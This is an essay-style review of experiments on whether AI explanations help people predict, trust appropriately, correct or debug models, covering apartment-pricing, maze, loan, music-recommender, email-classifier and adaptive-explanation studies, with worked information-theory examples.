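*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this question with 3,800 people. In the first, about 1,000 of the 1,250 participants worked with a model that estimated apartment prices, and the rest estimated prices without one. The model used either two facts about an apartment (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and its weights were either visible (a "clear" model) or hidden (a "black box"). Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded price for nearly all of the apartments, so the groups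 with a model differed only in how it was presented.

After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's price, saw it, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The last two apartments had unusual layouts. Apartment 11, which was real, had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model overpriced both because it ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

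People who saw the two-feature model with visible weights predicted its prices much better than the other groups did. On the ten ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box, even though the two-feature model's errors were smaller than their own. On apartment 12, people who could see the weights moved less far from the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. On apartment 11, visible weights made no reliable difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but an unplanned analysis found that people who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the actual price.

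Because apartment 12 had no true price, the researchers measured correction by how far people's estimates were from the model's. Someone who distrusted every price the model gave would seem good at correcting it on this measure. But a general difference in trust probably doesn't explain the result, because people did not follow the clear models more closely on ordinary apartments, and those with the clear eight-feature model followed it less closely than the other groups followed theirs.

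The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The results were nearly the same. People again predicted the clear two-feature model best, and those who saw weights again corrected apartment 12 less.

In the third experiment, 1,000 more people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that a model would be involved. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate next to the model's price, and gave a final estimate. This allowed the researchers to calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

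weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate toward the model's. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model price of $1.5 million and settles on $1.25 million has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. On average, people gave the clear two-feature model no more weight than the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its price for either of the odd apartments.

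The researchers ran a fourth experiment to find out why. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, half with its weights shown and half without, and they no longer had to guess what price the model would predict. The apartments included apartment 12 and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Next to these two, half of each group saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who didn't. With the message, both groups moved further from the model's prices, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

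### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload keeps people who are busy reading weights from noticing that an apartment is odd. This would explain why the red message helped, and why visible weights did no harm in the third experiment, where everyone had considered each apartment before seeing the model. Also, in the first two experiments, the clear eight-feature model showed the most numbers on the screen, and the people who used it were the worst at predicting the model and at estimating ordinary prices.

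However, the effect in the fourth experiment came from a display with only two weights and a fixed amount, which is not much to read. If too much information were the problem, eight weights should have hurt correction clearly more than two. But the number of features had not seemed to matter much for catching mistakes, which is why the researchers left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment.

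The red message drew attention to the bathrooms, but it also asked people to take an odd layout into account. That comes close to telling them that the price is wrong, so they may have lowered their estimates because of the request. For the stranger of the two apartments, the difference with the message was not significant (p = 0.10), but this does not rule out a smaller effect of the weights.

The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's price while making their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model had guessed its price well, and because that price was too high, so was the guess they saw. People with a black box had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower and closer to a sensible price.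 Predicting the model badly may therefore have helped them correct it. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, since seeing the weights still made people's corrections worse in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's price.

The experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the weights make a wrong price look justified. Someone who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 has a reason for the total and may accept it without feeling overwhelmed. Researchers could test this by asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had. If those who saw the weights remembered all three bathrooms but had still accepted the price, a failure to notice the bathrooms would not explain why they accepted it.

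Whatever the mechanism, a sentence about the apartment helped participants in the fourth experiment correct the model, while showing them the model's weights did not. The evidence comes from laypeople, one linear model and one kind of mistake, so specialists who check weights professionally might respond differently.

### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Results were similar for tasks with two possible answers. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had 300 people judge either whether someone earned a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants saw no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a rule that explained it, and they learned the right answer after each of 50 cases. The prediction made people more accurate about incomes, but adding the rule did not significantly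 improve their accuracy further. Neither the prediction nor the rule significantly affected accuracy about reoffending. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but the rules did not make them significantly better at it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a general reason for such results. They argue that an explanation helps someone decide a case only to the extent that it lets her verify whether the AI's answer is correct. They judge success by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

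Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI system reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can confirm the answer in seconds by checking that the route crosses no walls. If it does cross one, she still has to solve the maze herself, because another route may work.

The format of an explanation matters less than whether it lets people verify the model's answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born, they can check the answer against a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia. If a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlighting may correctly show what the model relied on, but the reviewer may have gone on to call the film terrible. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than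 the correctness of the explanation. For example, a route through a maze is useful because people can check it, even if the system didn't find its answer by following that route.

In support, they list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and all five achieved complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 did not achieve it. The remaining three did, but people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

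This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the studies' results were already known, which may have influenced their judgments. The tasks also differ between the five successes, which are a maze study and four question-answering studies, and the failures, many of which involve predicting whether someone will reoffend or repay a loan, where nobody can check the answer at the time. The pattern may therefore reflect differences in how easy the tasks are to check rather than in the quality of the explanations.

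A fairer test would compare different explanations on the same task. Fok and Weld describe a suitable one, in which the user has to say which of three exits from a maze is closest. They expect that drawing the shortest route to the exit the model recommends won't help much, because the user would still have to find the other two routes. Drawing the shortest routes to all three exits should help, because the user could then compare them. Fok and Weld don't test this conjecture.

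They also acknowledge that an explanation can expose a mistake without verifying an answer. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and the explanation highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. They think such cases are rare, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis. Even when she is right to reject the model's diagnosis, she has to make her own from scratch.

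It is also hard to say in advance which explanations allow verification. The loan officer could use the chart to spot a mistake if she knew about the repaid loans abroad, but not if she had only the form. Fok and Weld accept that verification depends on the user's knowledge and comes in degrees. But if researchers count every explanation that helps as one that allowed verification, no result could disprove the theory. To avoid this, they could measure how long users take to check an answer with and without each explanation, and use those times to predict which explanations will improve decisions.

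Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. If an explanation helps a user correct two of the AI's five errors but leads her to reverse three correct outputs, she ends up with 94 correct decisions, one fewer than the AI alone.

People who can tell when a model is wrong may still be unable to correct it. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10 percent of the time but always lets the user see whether it is right. Someone who classifies 80 percent of images correctly alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent with its help. Someone who classifies 50 percent correctly alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent, because they would notice all of the classifier's errors but correct only half of them.

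### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how the AI did alone, and how they did together. To make the results comparable, the paper expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

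Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better with an AI than without one (g = 0.64, 95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Showing people an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and the paper suggests that researchers put less emphasis on studying explanations.

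Explanations may still affect correction despite this result. The analysis compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, models and participants, and their results vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. They also analysed overall performance, where the effects could cancel out if explanations led people to accept more correct outputs and more wrong ones.

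Whether people or the AI performed better alone was a much better guide to the outcome. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
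|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have overridden the AI mostly where it was wrong, because choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have scored only between 73 and 81 percent. The hotel result doesn't require that skill. Someone who took the AI's answer in a random 78 percent of cases and her own in the rest would also average 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. That makes sense, since someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little to check the AI's answer against.

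### Following more advice and catching fewer errors

Newer trials report how people respond to correct advice separately from how they respond to wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the usual terms. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means telling the two apart and acting accordingly.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the separate figures are needed. The AI it tested used several kinds of input and was right in 75 percent of cases. Some participants saw only the AI's overall recommendation, while others also saw a separate recommendation for each kind of input and written explanations.

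| Measure | Overall advice only | With separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Appropriate responses overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall figure improved although people overrode fewer errors, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the overall figures would have been almost the same, at 55.8 and 56.4 percent. In signal-detection terms, people became much more reluctant to override (c rose from about 0.31 to 0.56) and only slightly better at telling right from wrong advice (d′ rose from about 0.31 to 0.38). Both groups also did worse than if they had always followed the AI, which would have been appropriate in 75 percent of cases. The differences between the groups can't be attributed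 to the explanations alone, because the second group also saw the separate recommendations. With explanations but no separate recommendations, the overall figure was 63.9 percent.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, studied when people switch to the AI's answer. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Different groups saw no explanation, highlighted facts, a bar chart or a text. The three kinds of explanation contained the same kind of information about which facts had mattered.

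When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched 48 percent of the time if the AI was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. The text was very persuasive but hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. People with experience of AI who read the same kind of text switched 51 percent of the time when the AI was right and 37 percent when it was wrong.

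Spillner and colleagues' comparison between formats is weaker than it looks because it combines groups from two rounds of the study. The groups with no explanation or highlighted facts came from the first round, where the researchers had scripted the AI's suggestions, while the groups with charts or text came from the second, which used a real model. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the suggestions. The analysis was also exploratory.

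The study's clearest finding is that people read little of what the AI gave them. In 45 percent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 percent of those who saw it did not comply. In that case the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. People generally spent only about half as long on a suggestion that matched their own answer as on one that didn't. An explanation is therefore unlikely to reveal a mistake that the user and the AI have both made.

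All of these trials grade decisions by their outcomes, so low rates of correction can reflect errors that nobody could have foreseen. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, one from a borrower who will repay and one from a borrower who won't. The AI makes the same recommendation for both. If an officer follows it each time, grading by outcome counts her reliance as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge her by whether she followed the AI when she could expect it to do better than she would.

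### What a user needs to know before repairing a model

To repair a model, a user also needs some idea of what to change inside it. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how much an explanation should contain to give users that idea. They separate soundness, how truthful each part of an explanation is, from completeness, how much of the system it describes. Soundness is close to what other researchers call correctness. A chart loses soundness if it simplifies the model's reasoning and completeness if it covers only part of that reasoning.

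Researchers built a music recommender that found artists through listeners with similar tastes and then chose songs with 100 decision trees. Each of 17 participants received one of four sets of explanations on paper, listened to up to eight recommended songs, and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers scored each participant's understanding by subtracting the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones.

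| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Other information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Several of the 100 trees | Flow chart, certainty, 15 similar listeners | Three of the four best scores |
| Low | High | A rule with a single feature | Flow chart, certainty, 15 similar listeners | Second-best average, but the three lowest ratings for trust |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | Certainty, 10 similar listeners | Mostly low scores |
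| High | Low | Several of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst scores |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overload people. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. People who saw detailed trees without the flow chart often concentrated on the trees and didn't learn how the system found artists. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs.

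Each group had only four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. They also seem to conflict with the apartment experiments, where the most detailed display did worst, but the tasks differed. Kulesza and colleagues asked people to explain the system, in sessions of up to two hours, while the apartment participants priced one home after another. Detail may help people who are studying a system but distract people who are using it. The music study also didn't test whether people could correct the recommender, since participants never changed it. An earlier study by the same group found that people who understood a recommender better also controlled it better, but a human instructor had taught them about it.

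### Giving people a way to act

Kulesza and colleagues later built EluciDebug, a text classifier that users could correct. According to *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020), EluciDebug showed which words had influenced an output and how much of the data belonged to each class. Users could then correct the output or tell the classifier which words should count for each class. They understood the system and corrected its mistakes better than people whose version had neither the explanations nor the option to adjust words.

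The second version lacked both features, so the comparison can't show which one helped. Smith-Renner and colleagues varied the two separately. They asked 180 people to review 20 emails that a simple model had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". The model had learned from only 16 emails and was right 76.5 percent of the time. Half of the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each output. Within each half, some people gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed each output, and some named three words that the model should use.

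The researchers applied each person's feedback only after the session, to a copy of the model, which they then tested on other emails. Corrected outputs raised accuracy to 83.6 percent on average, and suggested words raised it to 86.2 percent. Seeing explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

In this experiment, people improved the model without needing to know how it worked. They already knew the subject, and sorted 91 percent of the emails correctly themselves. The 20 corrected emails more than doubled the model's training data. Of the words suggested, 77 percent were not among the three that the model had relied on most for that email, so people were mainly adding their own knowledge of sport.

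Explanations might have helped more if people had been able to see the model change. A user could then have suggested "goalie", seen that the model still relied on "Toronto", and tried something else. A harder fault might also require an explanation. Almost any added knowledge would help a model trained on 16 emails, but someone has to find the specific fault in a well-trained model before correcting it.

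Explanations without any way to give feedback made people more frustrated with this weak model and less willing to trust or use it, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, with a model that was right 94.4 percent of the time, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. Many people also misunderstood how models are corrected. In the first experiment, 53 percent of those who gave no feedback expected the model to correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong, as if it would learn from the mistake by itself.

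### Faults that nobody suspects

Developers often hope that explanations will reveal flaws in a model that they don't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital prints on its images. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

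To test whether explanations would reveal such a fault, the researchers created faulty models. They added a signal (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to new images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the output switched to the class trained with the signal. They classed a model as faulty if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every signal.

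They tested feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how far an output depends on a concept that the user has specified, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output. The researchers asked how well each kind did in three situations:

- When the image contains the signal, does the explanation of the faulty model point to it?
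- When the image doesn't contain the signal, does the explanation of the faulty model look different from that of a normal one?
- When the image contains the signal but the model doesn't rely on it, does the explanation wrongly point to it?

If the developer knew what to look for, attributions and concept activation could reveal a visible signal such as a tag, but they were less effective for a blurred background. On images without the signal, none of the methods reliably distinguished faulty models from normal ones. An attribution map can't highlight a tag that isn't there, so an engineer who checked only untagged X-rays would see nothing wrong. Attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting signals that the model didn't use.

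The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants were told about possible spurious signals. None of the explanations helped the others detect the fault. Among those who were told, only concept activation helped, and only when the signal was visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the signal is unknown, and concludes that some may be able to detect it. But an explanation can contain a detectable trace of a fault that a developer wouldn't notice or recognise. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues is more direct evidence of what developers notice, and it suggests that explanations help people more with confirming a fault they already suspect than with finding one they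 don't.

### What the successful cases share

When people did correct a model, they had their own standard for judging it. They could see whether a route crossed a wall, they were good at identifying birds, or they knew hockey from baseball. At best, explanations made it easier to apply a standard people already had.

The explanations that helped people directed them to something they could check. A route shows a user which parts of the maze to inspect, and the red message prompted people to look again at the number of bathrooms. With concept activation, a developer can check whether her suspicion about stripes is justified. A list of weights may describe the model accurately, but it doesn't show which weight will cause a problem.

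To correct a model, people also needed a way to change it. Participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study could improve their models without an explanation because they had a way to change them. A user who has an explanation but no way to change the model may be able to describe a fault she can't fix.

In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights also helped the researchers themselves find its weakness. They saw that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, realised that this would go wrong when an apartment had few bedrooms, and invented apartment 12 to exploit it. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. The participants had the same two weights and presumably knew as much about bathrooms, but they were trying to price the apartment in front of them, while the researchers were looking for one that the model would get wrong.

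## What each further explanation adds

When a system explains the same model many times, how much each explanation adds depends on what the user has already learned. The loan officer might see a chart today, a similar case tomorrow and a counterfactual the day after, but she may not learn something new about the model each time.

### The chain rule

Information theory has an exact rule for this, called the chain rule. Let Y be what the officer wants to know, and let E₁ and E₂ be the first and second explanations:

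I(Y; E₁, E₂) = I(Y; E₁) + I(Y; E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the information that both explanations together give about Y. The first term on the right is the information that the first explanation gives by itself. The last term is the uncertainty about Y that the second explanation removes for someone who already has the first, so it can't exceed the uncertainty that remains after the first.

In the loan example, the model approves anyone with an income of at least T, where T is a whole number from 1 to 8. Suppose the officer learns that T is at most 4, which removes one of her three bits of uncertainty. She then sees that the model approved an applicant with an income of 4. This case would have removed one bit if she had seen it first, but now it removes none, because the model approves that applicant exactly when T is at most 4.

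The value of information adds up in the same way. If R is the average score of an ideal reasoner, then:

value of both = [R(E₁) − R(∅)] + [R(E₁, E₂) − R(E₁)]

The total is the same whichever explanation comes first, but each explanation's share of it can change with the order.

### Redundant and complementary explanations

In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less to someone who has the others, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and neither number alone shows whether they are.

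Two explanations of different aspects of a model may each be just as useful without the other. In that case their benefits add up, and the explanations are not complements in this sense. Papers on explainable AI often still call them complementary, meaning only that the second contains information the first does not.

Some explanations are useful only together. Suppose a chart shows the bar for credit history in either blue or orange. One colour means the input counted towards approval and the other means it counted towards refusal, but the officer doesn't know which is which. She can't work out the direction from the chart or the legend alone, but she can from both. Chen and Waggoner give a formal example with the same structure, in which a person must say whether two random bits differ.

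Two explanations can be both redundant and complementary. Suppose two reports state the same fact about the model, but one also contains the chart and the other contains the legend. The officer needs both the chart and the legend to learn the direction of credit history's effect. If that direction is as valuable to the officer as the shared fact, either report alone is worth one fact and both together are worth two. Two unrelated reports would give the same total, yet half of each report here repeats the other and the remaining half is useless alone. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that a widely used measure called interaction information mixes up these two effects. Their alternative measures redundancy and synergy (what only the combination reveals) separately. A designer could use the separate figures to decide what to cut and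 what to keep together.

### Three facts about the loan threshold

The order of explanations can hide what a user has learned. Suppose the officer can hear three facts about T:

- A: whether T is odd
- B: whether T is at most 4
- C: whether T is one of 1, 2, 5 and 6

Each fact gives her exactly one bit of information about T, in any order, and all three together identify T. The table shows how her uncertainty and her best possible accuracy change as she learns the facts in two orders. The third column is her average uncertainty about the model's decision on one applicant.

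| Facts heard | Uncertainty about T | Uncertainty about a decision | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 bits | 0.70 bits | 75% |
| B | 2 bits | 0.33 bits | 87.5% |
| B, C | 1 bit | 0.13 bits | 93.75% |
| B, C, A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| | | | |
| None | 3 bits | 0.70 bits | 75% |
| A | 2 bits | 0.66 bits | 75% |
| A, C | 1 bit | 0.50 bits | 75% |
| A, C, B | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

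Take the case where T is 5. After B and C, the officer knows that T is above 4 and in the list, so it must be 5 or 6. The two values lead to different decisions only for an income of 5. She is certain about the other seven incomes and has to guess that one:

(7 × 1 + 1 × ½) ÷ 8 = 93.75%

After A and C, she knows that T is odd and in the list, so it must be 1 or 5. She has again narrowed eight values to two, but these two lead to different decisions for incomes 1, 2, 3 and 4:

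(4 × 1 + 4 × ½) ÷ 8 = 75%

The same holds for any other T. B and C always leave two neighbouring values, while A and C always leave two values four apart.

If a researcher tested the officer after each fact in the order A, C, B, she would show no improvement after A or C and then gain 25 points after B. B adds only 12.5 points for someone who hears it first. The other half of the gain depends on A and C, which had already removed two of her three bits of uncertainty. The researcher might wrongly conclude that A and C taught her nothing and that B produced the whole gain.

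Her predictions did change during the flat part of the curve. At first she could be certain only about an income of 8. After A and C, she is certain about four incomes and knows that she is guessing on the other four. Knowing this would already be useful if she could pass uncertain applications to a colleague. A researcher could detect the change by asking her for probabilities instead of a plain "approve" or "refuse", which would show her uncertainty about a decision falling from 0.70 bits to 0.50.

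### Choosing the next explanation

A greedy method picks the explanation that will help most at each step. It does well with these three facts. It picks B first. A would still add nothing at that point, so it picks C next and then A. A designer who tests each fact separately and throws out those that don't help would do worse, because he would keep only B and never get the officer past 87.5 percent.

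Greedy choice, which picks whichever explanation helps most at each step, can fail when some explanations help only in combination. Suppose the officer wants to know whether credit history counted for or against an applicant, and has time for two explanations. She can look at the coloured chart, look at the legend, or ask a colleague who is right 60 percent of the time. The chart or the legend alone would leave her at 50 percent accuracy, so a greedy method picks the colleague first. Adding just the chart or just the legend then doesn't improve her accuracy, so she ends at 60 percent, although the chart and legend together would have brought her to 100 percent.

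Chen and Waggoner prove a general version of this contrast. If the signals are substitutes, efficient methods can find a selection that achieves at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the largest possible gain. If they are complements, no method can guarantee any share of that gain unless the number of combinations it evaluates grows exponentially with the number of signals.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey, describes a method by Qian and Unhelkar that searches for the most informative sequence of explanations rather than the best next one. The method relies on a simulated user, and according to the survey, researchers don't yet know how closely such simulations match the way people think.

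### When two explanations are too many

Unlike an ideal reasoner, people need time and attention to process even an explanation they end up ignoring. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) examined this burden. Its 124 participants watched a program play a simple war game by choosing which of four targets to attack. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the points the program expected from each choice, some saw both, and some saw neither. Participants predicted the program's choice before each of 14 decisions and described how it worked at the end.

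People who saw both explanations described the program significantly better than people who saw neither. The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the program chose actions to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it changed its behaviour when it was about to lose, 10 had seen the maps. Only eight people noticed that the program wrongly predicted penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars.

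At three of the decisions, people with both explanations predicted the program's action least accurately of any group, and people with neither predicted it most accurately. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while a person without explanations could guess correctly that the program would attack the weakest enemy. At every decision, the extra time people took with both explanations was also greater than the sum of the extra times for the maps alone and the bars alone. People with both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The second explanation therefore seems to have taken longer to use than it would have alone, perhaps because people had to work out how it fitted with the first.

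In Anderson and colleagues' study, no group's accuracy improved over the 14 decisions. Some participants may still have learned, because every decision was different and some were much harder than others, which could have hidden any improvement.

### Explanations chosen from the user's mistakes

Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, tested whether a sequence of explanations works better if a program chooses each one according to what the user has understood so far. They treat explaining as a feedback loop and describe it in the terms of reinforcement learning, a method for finding which actions earn the most reward:

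- The state, s, is what the program can observe of the user's mental model.
- The action, a, is the explanation it shows her.
- The reward, r, is how well she then predicts the model, f.
- The policy, μ, is the rule that picks an explanation for each state.

The best explanation for a user in state s is the one that maximises what Yeung and colleagues call contextual interpretability:

a* = argmax p(f, a | s)

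They break this quantity down in two ways:

p(f, a | s) = p(f | a, s) × p(a | s) = p(a | f, s) × p(f | s)

In the first version, p(f | a, s) is how interpretable the model is to the user once she has the explanation, and p(a | s) is a prior weight for the explanation. In the second, p(a | f, s) is how interpretable the explanation is to her, and p(f | s) is how well she already understands the model. Since p(f | s) is the same whichever explanation comes next, only p(a | f, s) affects which one is chosen. Yeung and colleagues write these terms as probabilities but did not estimate any of them. In their experiments, they used the user's score on a simulation test in place of the whole expression.

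A policy that plans ahead should maximise Q, the total reward it can expect from the current round onwards:

μ* = argmax Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))]

Here E is the expected value, s′ is the user's state after the explanation, and γ sets how much later rounds count. Yeung and colleagues set γ to 0, which makes their policy greedy, meaning that only the next score matters. In the loan example, A would have no value under a greedy policy until the officer knew both B and C.

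The policy is also written by hand rather than learned. In each round, it explains the category of images on which the user predicted the model worst in the previous round. This is a sensible guess, since the weakest category has the most room for improvement. But a user may be weak in a category because its explanation doesn't help her, and the policy would then show it to her again.

The model was a neural network that told apart two similar-looking Japanese characters in old cursive handwriting and was right 85 percent of the time. Participants came from an online platform. The task was presented to them as sorting "moon" and "sun" symbols so that few could rely on prior knowledge. They first had to pass a test on what the different kinds of explanation mean.

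The images fell into four categories, since each of the two characters could be classified correctly or mistaken for the other. For each category, Yeung and colleagues chose three typical images and prepared two explanations, one made of saliency maps and one of prototypes, for a total of eight explanations.

Participants completed a baseline round with one example of each character and no explanation, then five rounds with an explanation. In each of those five, they rated their satisfaction with the explanation and then predicted the model's output for twelve images, three from each category. They were never told whether their predictions were right. The images were balanced, as in Hase and Bansal's test, so that reading the characters correctly was not enough to predict the model's output.

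Three experiments involved 488 people, who took part fully or partially. One experiment used only saliency maps, another used only prototypes, and the third used both. In the third, the policy picked whichever type the participant had rated higher on average. Each experiment compared the policy with random choices from the same explanations.

| Experiment | Scores over the five rounds | Policy compared with random choice |
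|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Rose, then levelled off | About the same |
| Prototypes | Rose, then levelled off | Higher in every round |
| Both | Kept rising | Higher in every round |

Scores rose by more than half a standard deviation from the baseline with prototypes and with both types of explanation. Yeung and colleagues suggest that choosing explanations based on a user's mental model may help the user predict the model, and that different types of explanation may provide complementary information.

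### What the rising scores can support

The advantage of the policy over random choice is uncertain. Yeung and colleagues report large standard errors and no significance tests. If the 488 people had split evenly into six groups, each would have had about 81, and not all of them finished. The policy came out ahead in all five rounds, but these are not five independent results, because each group contained the same people throughout. A group that happened to contain quicker learners would stay ahead without any help from the policy.

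The effect sizes compare each round with the same group's baseline, so they measure how much people improved but not how much of that improvement came from the policy. People who got random explanations also improved by more than half a standard deviation.

Some of that improvement may come from practice. Participants judged the same twelve images six times. They got no feedback, so they couldn't memorise the right answers, but they had time to get used to an unfamiliar script and to notice details they had missed. The policy also selected explanations based on mistakes on those same images. Even if the policy worked, people may have learned about the twelve images rather than about the model.

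There was no group without explanations to show the effect of practice, and randomly chosen explanations can't replace one, because they contain information too. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), whether useful explanations significantly reduced errors depended on the comparison group. The 189 participants learned to pick the best age for claiming a pension. They all saw the right answer after each practice task, and some also got either a useful explanation or an empty one with no new information. On a later test without explanations, people who had received useful ones made significantly smaller errors than people who had received empty ones. They also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than people who had received no explanation, but the difference in errors between those two groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

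Dropouts could also have raised the curves. If people who made no progress were more likely to quit, the average of those who remained would rise even if nobody was still learning.

The curves may differ in shape simply because the experiments had different numbers of explanations to show. Those with one type of explanation had only four for five rounds, so everyone who finished must have seen at least one of them twice. By the chain rule, a repeat adds no information, though it may remind people of what they forgot. With both types there were eight explanations, so the combined curve could have kept rising because there were more left to show, not because the two types worked well together. A participant who always preferred prototypes might have seen hardly any saliency maps under the policy. Yeung and colleagues partly recognise this when they suggest that matching people's preferences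 may explain the result.

The experiments show that people predicted the model better after several rounds with explanations than before the first round, but not that the second or the fifth explanation added anything. The later explanations may still have been informative, since facts A and C would also have produced a flat curve. Aiming prototypes at people's mistakes is worth testing again.

### Stronger evidence for adapting to the user

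Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, ran a better-controlled test of a similar idea. Their explanations were demonstrations of a simulated robot moving around a grid. Each one narrows down what the robot's program is designed to achieve. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the penalty for crossing mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If it later drives through mud to avoid a four-step detour, the learner also knows that the mud penalty is no larger than the penalty for four steps.

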